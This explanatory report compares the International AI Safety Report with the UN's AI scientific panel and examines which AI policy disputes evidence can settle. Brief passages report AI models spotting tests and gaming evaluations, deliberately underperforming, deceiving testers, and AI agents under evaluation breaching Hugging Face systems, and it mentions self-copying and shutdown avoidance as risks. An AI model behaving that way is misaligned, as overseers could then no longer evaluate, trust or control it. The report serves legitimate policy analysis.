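# International scientific assessment of AI: how expert panels can give governments a shared set of facts

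## What a scientific assessment is, and which ones exist for AI

An international scientific assessment is a report in which a group of experts judges what the existing research on a subject shows, how strong the evidence is, and what it leaves unanswered. The report is for governments that have decisions to make about the subject. The experts do not run new experiments or set rules. Governments have used such reports for decades in environmental policy, and the best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The hope is that countries that want different policies can at least argue from the same facts.

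AI now has two such efforts. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) grew out of a summit of governments in 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) is a body of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

### What sets an assessment apart

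The UN General Assembly gave a usable definition of a scientific assessment in the UN Panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), where it asked for "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research". A research paper reports one team's new result, while assessors examine many such results, some of which conflict, and judge what they show overall.

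A safety test covers even less. A developer or government institute gives one model a set of tasks and records what happens, and the result applies only to that model under those conditions. Assessors can judge how reliable the tests are as a whole and identify problems that a government might miss if it read only one result. In the second Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations.

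Advisory boards recommend what to do. The UN Secretary-General convened one for AI, the High-Level Advisory Body, in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel, among other things. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* distinguishes the Panel from that body, which was temporary and gave policy advice to one official. It also distinguishes the Panel from regulators, because the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

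The UN describes this kind of assessment as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that the experts inform a choice without recommending one. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI endorses no particular law, but it says that safe use of AI in education and mental health "requires dedicated investments and policies", which a finance minister could fairly read as advice.

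### The environmental models

Most of the experience with international assessment comes from three environmental efforts. The IPCC has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Scientists assess the evidence and write the chapters. Governments help frame the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A full cycle takes six to seven years, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

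The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does similar work on species, habitats and the benefits people get from them. Governments founded it in 2012, and it divides work between officials and scientists much as the IPCC does. According to Oweke, its cycle lasts three years.

The ozone assessment panels have a narrower job. They report to the parties of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. The treaty requires those governments to review their controls against current evidence at least every four years. The panels therefore always write for governments that have a scheduled decision to make, which neither AI body does.

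### The Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the governments attending commissioned a review of the science on advanced AI. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May 2024. Its 75 contributing experts included an advisory panel of nominees from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. It describes research on these models as "not yet settled science". The contributors acknowledged that they disagreed on questions "minor and major", and the report has a section for differing views.

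The first full edition followed in January 2025 under the present name. Because a year is a long time between editions in this field, the team also published two shorter Key Updates in 2025. The October update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management.

The second full report came out in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it and more than 100 experts contributed. Its advisory panel had nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United States had a nominee in 2024 but not this time.

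Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the subject to what they call emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They kept cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered. One reason they give is that a narrower report would complement the UN Panel's.

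### The UN Panel

The UN moved more slowly and formally. In September 2024 its member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces the text, which commits them to a multidisciplinary scientific panel on AI "with balanced geographic representation". Negotiators then spent months on the panel's terms and disagreed over how much governments should steer the experts. The General Assembly adopted the terms by consensus in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

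Under the resolution, the Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must submit one summary report a year to the Assembly and may add thematic briefs (short reports on a single pressing issue) when they think one is necessary. The Panel's work excludes military uses of AI. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN forum where the Panel presents its report.

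The consensus did not hold for the appointments, which the United Nations record of the February 2026 session shows were put to a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States one of the two against. The members first met on 3 March and elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The Preliminary Report came out on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. It covers seven domains, from the science of AI through economics and security to child safety. Four months is very little time for that range, and the Panel itself presents the report as the start of its work.

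On 21 September the Panel issued its first thematic brief. The accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the brief's subject as a breach of systems at the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI. (An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal using tools, with little human supervision.) The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's mandate during its review of the Global Digital Compact, also scheduled for 2027.

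The main differences between the two efforts are these:

| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Sponsor** | Governments at the Bletchley summit; the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute, run the secretariat | UN General Assembly; UN staff run the secretariat |
| **Size** | Over 30 writers, over 100 contributing experts | 40 members |
| **Scope** | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
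| **Output** | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between | One report a year, plus thematic briefs |
| **Who controls the text** | The chair and the writers; government nominees give technical feedback only | The members, by broad consensus; the UN neither reviews nor approves it |

As the last row shows, the biggest difference from the IPCC is that no government can veto a sentence in either AI report. The drawback for the UN report is some uncertainty about who endorses which claims. The Panel says that its members broadly agree with the report and that it does not expect any member to endorse every point.

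The Safety Report and the UN Panel also share several people. Bengio is involved in both. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who sit on the Panel, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and Hoda Heidari, another Panel member, helped write the 2024 interim report. The overlap probably helps the two teams avoid repeating each other. It also means that a government that finds the same conclusion in both reports does not have two fully independent confirmations of it.

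### The evidence dilemma

Both AI bodies assess a science they call unsettled, whereas climate researchers had decades of measurements when the IPCC began. Both justify their work by the evidence dilemma: AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so policymakers must either act on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence and perhaps act too late.

Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that move early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions only the risk of waiting, which is that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to use it. A reader who starts from the Panel's wording will lean towards acting sooner, partly because that wording leaves out the risk of acting too early.

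AI companies faced the dilemma on a small scale in 2025. Several of them tested new models before release for whether they could meaningfully help a novice develop biological weapons, and could not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released the models with additional safeguards. The companies had no proof that the danger was real, but waiting for proof could have meant waiting until someone tried to develop a weapon with a model's help.

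Evidence about AI capabilities can go out of date within a year. The Panel cites a study showing that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, which means it grows to roughly three to eight times its starting value in a year. If the trend holds, the figure in one annual report will be too low by that factor when the next appears. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rises by less than one per cent a year, so the basic numbers in a climate report stay accurate for longer.

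Bengio and colleagues aim only to ease the dilemma, by setting out what researchers know about each risk as concretely as they can and marking the gaps. Even with an assessment, a government still has to choose between early action and delay, but it can know how much evidence it has.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

An assessment can be correct and still have no effect. The usual explanation comes from David Cash, William Clark and their co-authors, who studied how scientific information reaches decision-makers. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), they concluded that efforts to inform decision-makers are more likely to succeed when the information is salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), an earlier working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues, defines these qualities at greater length.

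Credibility means that an audience finds the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Relevance, also called "salience", means that the information bears on a choice the audience faces, arrives at the right time and has the right scale. Legitimacy means that the audience regards the process as fair and believes that its own interests and circumstances were considered. The title of a talk by Cash (2005), *So What? Do You Believe It? Was It Fair?*, expresses relevance, credibility and legitimacy as questions to ask about a report.

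All three are perceptions that vary with the audience, so one government can see a document as fair while another sees it as rigged. Few officials can check the science themselves, so they judge credibility by who took part and which organisations backed the work.

Cash and colleagues also argue that an assessment must meet a minimum standard for each quality, and that strength in two does not make up for failure in the third. Their example of failed relevance is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s. Its intended readers, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The early IPCC ran into trouble over legitimacy when participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

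Their original case studies cover subjects quite different from AI: water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. In the successful cases, the users were often farmers or local managers who worked with the scientists for years. The authors also admit that they found no formula for balancing the three qualities. The scheme is probably more useful for explaining why an assessment failed than for designing one.

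Involving governments in a scientific assessment makes it more relevant, and more legitimate at least to the governments taking part, but it can also make the findings less credible. The IPCC's summary for policymakers illustrates this conflict. Governments that help choose the questions get answers they can use, and they cannot easily disown a text they have approved line by line. But this procedure also has diplomats editing scientists' sentences, and readers who suspect that politics shaped the wording will believe it less. Keeping governments out makes the findings look less political, but the experts then have to guess what officials need to know.

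Improving one of these qualities does not always weaken the others. Cash and colleagues note that adding scientists from developing countries to an assessment dominated by scientists from rich countries can improve all three, because the added scientists bring missing knowledge and ask different questions, and their countries gain a stake in the result. The same reasoning supports the UN Panel's regional balance.

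On the text itself, though, both AI bodies have put credibility first. Governments nominate advisers to the Safety Report and vote on the UN Panel's membership, but they have little formal influence over the findings beyond that. Oweke's Council on Foreign Relations article warns that experts who work in complete isolation from governments may produce findings that policymakers have no use for.

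## Sorting the disagreements that evidence can settle from those it cannot

Experts who write without governments present still have to decide which of the governments' disagreements to address. A good measurement can settle some of them, but others would remain even if both sides had read and believed all the same research. Assessors who treat the two kinds alike will either claim too much for the science or leave unresolved a question it could have settled.

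Disputes about AI fall roughly into five kinds:

| What people disagree about | Example | What an assessment can do |
|---|---|---|
| **What has been measured** | Has AI made AI research faster? | Settle it, if the right data exist |
| **What a term means** | What counts as "AI"? | Settle the usage within the report, and show what other usages would change |
| **What will happen** | Will people lose control of AI systems this century? | Narrow it |
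| **How much proof to require before acting** | Should a developer stop at a warning sign or wait for confirmation? | Narrow it a little, by estimating the cost of each possible mistake |
| **What matters most** | Is national independence in AI worth a higher risk of misuse? | Only set it out clearly |

Most disputes mix several of these kinds of disagreement. Two ministers who argue about restricting powerful models may disagree on every row of the table, and it helps to find out which of those disagreements matter before anyone commissions more research.

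### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more, AI could advance faster than any government has planned for. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In the autumn of 2026, three leading developers published figures on it that seem to conflict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent fixing a serious bug. OpenAI's researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown a lot too, which would have let people run more experiments anyway.

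OpenAI published a second report in November that looked more closely at results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that AI led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by the company's own models. This figure does not measure speed. If AI took over a quarter of the research and did it as fast as people had, the figure would rise to about 25%, but the pace of progress would not change.

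In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google looked directly at the pace of gains in model capability and found no significant change. The company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, even though AI by then wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict this. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI help may be what keeps the pace steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to how often the lab releases models, which can increase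 without the models improving any faster.

OpenAI counted effort and completed tasks, Anthropic estimated a share of the work, and Google measured the pace of improvement. These figures can all be right at once, but only Google's measures what governments care about.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

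METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models depends heavily on method. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores for Anthropic's models since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4.

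Other scientists cannot easily check which choice is best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

Anthropic and Redwood Research also disagree about how much progress speeds up when staff work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity boost roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that staff working five times as fast would be enough. If METR is right that progress has already doubled, mostly because of AI, then Anthropic's estimate looks too high, unless its staff had become something like forty times as productive by October.

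A common measure could settle most of this disagreement. Each company would score its best internal models on the same private tests and record when each model finished training. Assessors would compare yearly gains in scores before and after researchers began to rely on AI agents, then subtract the gains that extra computing power and staff would have produced anyway. The companies already do part of this, since OpenAI and Anthropic each track a version of the Epoch index and Google has its own index. To test whether AI caused any speed-up, a company could also withhold agents from randomly chosen projects and compare the results.

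*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also proposes collecting other figures, such as how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of people. These would help explain a change in pace, but they could not replace a direct measure of it.

The companies would have to agree to all this. Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. The public now depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

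### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

The disagreement about AI's effect on jobs also appears to be about facts. The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* cites relative employment declines of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

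That may be right, but studies in the two countries have measured different things. The best-known American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), used payroll records to compare young workers in occupations exposed to AI with workers in less exposed ones. A relative decline of 15% therefore does not mean that 15% of these young people lost their jobs, because part of the gap can come from employment growth in the less exposed occupations.

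*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed workers of all ages in eleven occupations in Denmark about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners and keeping the staff they have, the American method would detect the change, but an average over people already in work could miss most of it. Both results could then be true in the same country.

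Assessors could narrow this dispute a good deal by asking for the same calculation for both countries, with the same age group, months and definition of exposure. If the gap between the countries remained, the Panel's explanation would be much stronger. Assessors would also need to rule out other causes, since higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring affected some of the same American occupations.

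Neither result is much use to a government whose people mostly work informally. The Panel warns that economic studies of AI lean towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work, and reanalysing American or Danish records will not fill that gap.

### What the UN Panel means by AI

Arguments over a word can matter because the choice of word may determine which evidence counts. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the UN Panel's definition, in which AI systems "perceive, learn and act" and learn "from experience represented by data".

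Salvaggio traces how official definitions of AI stopped mentioning people. In 2019 the OECD described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision removed both phrases. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design, but the Panel's definition leaves it out again and does not mention objectives. Salvaggio argues that this makes machines alone seem responsible for harm, and that governments that adopt the definition will find it harder to hold developers to account.

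The Panel has a good defence, because a definition has to pick out a class of things but need not state who is responsible for them. A traffic law can define a motor vehicle without mentioning drivers and still hold drivers liable. "Experience" is also an ordinary technical term in this field. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* defines learning as improvement with experience, without implying that programs have inner lives.

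The old phrase "human-defined objectives" would also cause a problem, because training can leave a model with aims that nobody chose. A definition that required human-defined objectives might exclude the systems that worry people most. The *Preliminary Report* does discuss developers elsewhere, pointing out that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

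The definition is defensible, but the Panel could improve it by adopting the EU's reference to design. This would not exclude any system the report covers, since people design all of them.

Salvaggio also complains, probably more importantly, that the report tends to draw its harms from language models and its benefits from other kinds of AI. The Panel says its main topic is general-purpose systems, yet its leading example of a scientific benefit is AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts protein structures. A minister who weighs AlphaFold's benefits against the harms of chatbots is comparing two different technologies that are both called AI. The Panel could fix this by stating which kind of system produced each benefit and harm.

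### Help for novices who want biological weapons

Whether chatbots make it easier for an untrained person to build a biological weapon is partly a matter of measurement and partly one of forecasting. The UN Panel says cautiously that advanced abilities "may allow novice private actors" to misuse AI in several fields, including biotechnology.

Researchers can test part of this directly by giving novices harmless laboratory work that resembles the dangerous kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people, some of whom could use language models while the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the language-model group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core series of tasks, which is no real difference. The language-model group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The pooled estimate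 was a 1.4-fold improvement, but the data were consistent with anything from a modest loss to more than a doubling.

That result is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but so few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would narrow the dispute more than further argument would.

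Experts have also tried to estimate how much risk test results imply. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most expected this to take until after 2030, but models had reached that level by 2025.

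The results of the trial and the survey differ because they concern different steps. A model can answer a virologist's questions well, and a beginner who follows its advice can still ruin the experiment. Nobody has good data on how often good written answers lead to success in the laboratory, or on how many people would try.

Several of the obstacles to measurement that the UN Panel lists are especially serious here. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Models now score so highly on many benchmarks that the tests no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. Models can also often tell when they are being tested, and some may deliberately do worse, which makes a low score weaker evidence of safety. The Panel also lists models that have memorised the answers, models that deceive their testers, and agents whose long, unsupervised tasks are hard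 to test at all.

### Why forecasts of catastrophe differ so much

Informed people put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from far below one per cent to well above ten per cent. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the sources of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. The eleven participants who were worried about AI were mostly specialists in AI risk, and the eleven sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions.

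The participants read and debated each other's arguments for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a comparable disaster before 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The final medians still differed by a factor of more than 150.

The researchers also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would on average close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. In 2026, AI agents breached Hugging Face, which is evidence of roughly this sort, and it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

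Little of the gap was open to evidence because much of the dispute was about speed, and about whether people would notice problems and correct them in time. Test results from the next few years provide only a little evidence on those questions. The groups did not disagree much about how capable AI would become, since both thought that very powerful systems would probably arrive before 2100. They were also much closer over a longer period. When asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%.

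Multiplying probabilities makes the gap between two estimates of catastrophic risk look larger than the underlying disagreement. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong in turn. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, once the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 17%. Someone who gives each step 25% arrives at about 0.1%. The two differ by less than a factor of three at each step but by a factor of about 170 at the end. An assessment that reported the steps separately would show readers where the difference comes from, and some of the steps are easier to study than the final outcome.

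Track records do not show whom to believe either. In 2025 the Institute scored the short-term predictions from its 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. AI won gold that year. Both groups had underestimated progress, but participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relation to how worried they were about catastrophe.

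Choosing experts from the right profession would not help much either. The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began publishing forecasts in 2025, follows 339 specialists. In the first results, panel members disagreed widely about the course of AI, but there was no systematic difference among computer scientists, economists, people in the industry and policy specialists.

Part of the forecasting dispute is about measurement, and assessors can clear up that part. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that agents should be able to handle according to benchmark trends with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the trend implied tasks of 26.7 hours by September 2026. That was 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI's own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google's (about 9 minutes).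 The comparison is rough, partly because some of the jobs that researchers give agents may be impossible. Still, a forecast of how soon AI could replace researchers will give a much earlier date if it uses the benchmark figure instead of the workplace figure.

Better data will leave much of the dispute unresolved. CSET concludes that an "intelligence explosion", meaning runaway self-improvement, may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

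### How much proof is enough

People can agree about a risk and still disagree about when to act on it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That finding would call for action under a rule to act unless the company can rule out a crossing, but not under a rule to act only once a crossing is proven.

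The choice between those rules depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would certainly prevent a harm of size *H*, which would otherwise happen with probability *p*. The precaution is worth taking when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the harm is a thousand times as large as the cost, a probability of 0.1% is enough. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration ended just above that level, so in that case both they and the worried group should support the precaution. If the harm is only twenty times the cost, the threshold rises to 5%, and only the worried group should support it.

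An assessment can therefore help even when it cannot settle the probability, by estimating the downsides of precautions and how well they work. OpenAI has published a small piece of such evidence. On 7 August 2026, after preliminary signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted work on the model to more secure computing environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within the training work OpenAI analysed. About 85% of that computing power went to other models, so acting on weak evidence left little of it idle, at least for a week at one company. The figures do not measure the consequences of delaying Astra itself.

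More information does not always lead people to the same threshold for action. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, knows the company's research as well as anyone. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September he called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. Around the same time, OpenAI reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

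### What matters most

Some disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the evidence. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are one example. The UN Panel describes the trade-off. A country that uses such a model can keep sensitive data at home, adapt the model to its own languages, and know that no foreign company can cut off access. But others can strip out the safeguards just as easily, and the developer has almost no means of seeing or stopping misuse.

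Assessors can study how often people remove safeguards, what damage follows, and how much local adaptation improves a health service, but they cannot determine how much extra risk of misuse a country should accept for the sake of independence. Two governments can both read the report correctly and still disagree about this. One that has seen a foreign supplier withdraw a vital service may accept much more risk than one whose hospitals have just suffered an AI-assisted cyberattack.

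## Writing the mandate

Governments that disagree about how much risk to accept will also want different things from an assessment. They try to settle these differences in the mandate, the founding text that sets out who convenes the experts, what the experts may examine and what they may not. Changing the mandate requires new negotiations, so a vague or one-sided clause can affect reports for years.

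### Who should convene the experts

The UN's main advantage is that nearly every country belongs to it. Before either AI assessment existed, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, including Bengio, 2023) proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, with the IPCC as one model. The paper argued that expert disagreement was hindering collective action, and that governments might have to act on some dangers before any harm occurred, which is hard without an agreed account of where the technology is heading.

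Ho and colleagues also concluded that a commission aiming at broad political representation might fail to build a scientific consensus, because researchers on AI risk lack the mature discipline that helps climate scientists withstand political pressure. They thought less formal advisory panels might respond faster.

A coalition of willing states can move quickly, as the Safety Report showed. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) praised how much the report's team had done in a short time. But only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the British government set the procedures alone.

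Pouget and colleagues thought no single body could do the whole job. Including more countries makes the work slower, and covering more topics makes the result less coherent. Relying on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information, much of which companies hold. They therefore recommended two assessments. The UN would run a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce the other every year, covering only the risks of advanced AI.

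Three possible hosts were considered for the annual report. The network of national AI safety institutes was the natural choice to continue the British effort, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had a strong record of similar work but a restricted membership. The International Science Council raised fewer geopolitical concerns but had weaker funding.

Governments did end up with two assessments, but the UN one is close to a design that Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They had warned that a purely technical, scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. During the negotiations, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) offered a compromise in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Their detailed submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed a council of 40 member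 states and a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. The final resolution does not include such a council.

A treaty body would have a different advantage. Like the ozone panels, it would write for readers who had a decision to make. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties that would restrict AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The parties would need regular scientific advice because they would have to keep revising the limit as training became more efficient. One proposal has them meeting at least once a year to do so. But no such treaty exists, and the proposed limits run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Governments would probably need an assessment before they could agree on a treaty to host one.

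A scientific society could avoid much of the diplomacy. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes giving the role to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He regards the Safety Report as the best synthesis of evidence available, but argues that nobody has a process for getting scientists to agree on what the evidence means. NeurIPS could try one with few resources, using a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. He suggests starting with technical questions that are delaying policy, such as which model evaluations are trustworthy.

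Bommasani concedes that the AI industry has a large presence at NeurIPS and helps to pay for it, though he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. A bigger weakness is that he considers a process legitimate if it reflects expertise and scientists can easily join it. A government with few AI researchers would probably want more than that, and many of its questions, such as those about schools or jobs, fall outside the expertise of most people at the conference. NeurIPS would therefore be a poor substitute for an assessment, though a good source of evidence for one.

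He also warns that parallel attempts to form a consensus can fragment it. This is a real danger if two assessments answer the same question differently, but a much smaller one if they divide the subject between them.

### What to cover

A report on risks alone can alienate countries whose main fear is missing out on AI. Pouget and colleagues put China, France and many low-income countries in this group. Covering benefits too brings these countries in, but it slows the work, gives governments more to argue about, and may worry those that want a clear focus on danger. The focus on risks had already drawn an objection in 2024, when Ireland's representative called the general tone of the Safety Report's interim edition "excessively negative".

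The General Assembly gave the UN Panel a broad mandate that was not restricted to the most capable models. The first draft, from March 2025, listed "capabilities" alongside opportunities, risks and impacts. The word was gone by June, but its removal made little practical difference, since nobody can judge the risks of a technology without asking what it can do.

Bengio and colleagues instead narrowed the 2026 Safety Report to emerging risks, partly to complement the UN Panel. This is close to the division of work that Pouget and colleagues had recommended. They argued that advanced AI changes so fast, and is so hard to study, that it needs a dedicated process that is faster and has more technical depth than the UN could manage.

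The division works only if the UN Panel takes up what the Safety Report dropped, such as bias, privacy and copyright. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the Panel gave the most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covered the harms of systems already in use much less thoroughly. If they are right, the two bodies are covering the same topics. But the Panel had only four months, and its co-chairs have said they relied on the Safety Report for a synthesis of risks, so the 2027 report will be a fairer test.

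### Resolution 79/325 and its drafts

The final text has a preamble and twelve paragraphs. The drafts compared here are the second revision, from June 2025, and the revisions of 24 June and 17 July.

| Paragraph | Final text, 26 August 2025 | What changed during the summer |
|---|---|---|
| **Preamble** | Limits the Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI | Negotiators tightened the wording twice |
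| **1** | 40 members "with balanced geographic representation"; one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs; co-chairs from one developed and one developing country; working groups; up to two updates a year to the Assembly | The 24 June draft added the words on geographic representation, the working groups and the second update |
| **2** | Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so | The second revision only encouraged disclosure |
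| **3** | The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people; no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation | The nationality limit and the role of governments' nominations both changed repeatedly |
| **4–7** | The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its co-chairs summarise each meeting | The 24 June draft added open-source AI to the topics |
| **8** | The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue consult governments on "common understandings" about AI governance | Earlier drafts called for a resolution, then a declaration |
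| **9** | UN agencies should consider the Panel's work when they help countries build AI capacity | The second revision had no such paragraph |
| **10–11** | The UN provides staff support within existing resources; donors may contribute, publicly | The 24 June draft added the requirement to make contributions public |
| **12** | The Assembly may decide in 2027 whether to continue these arrangements | The second revision promised only a review |

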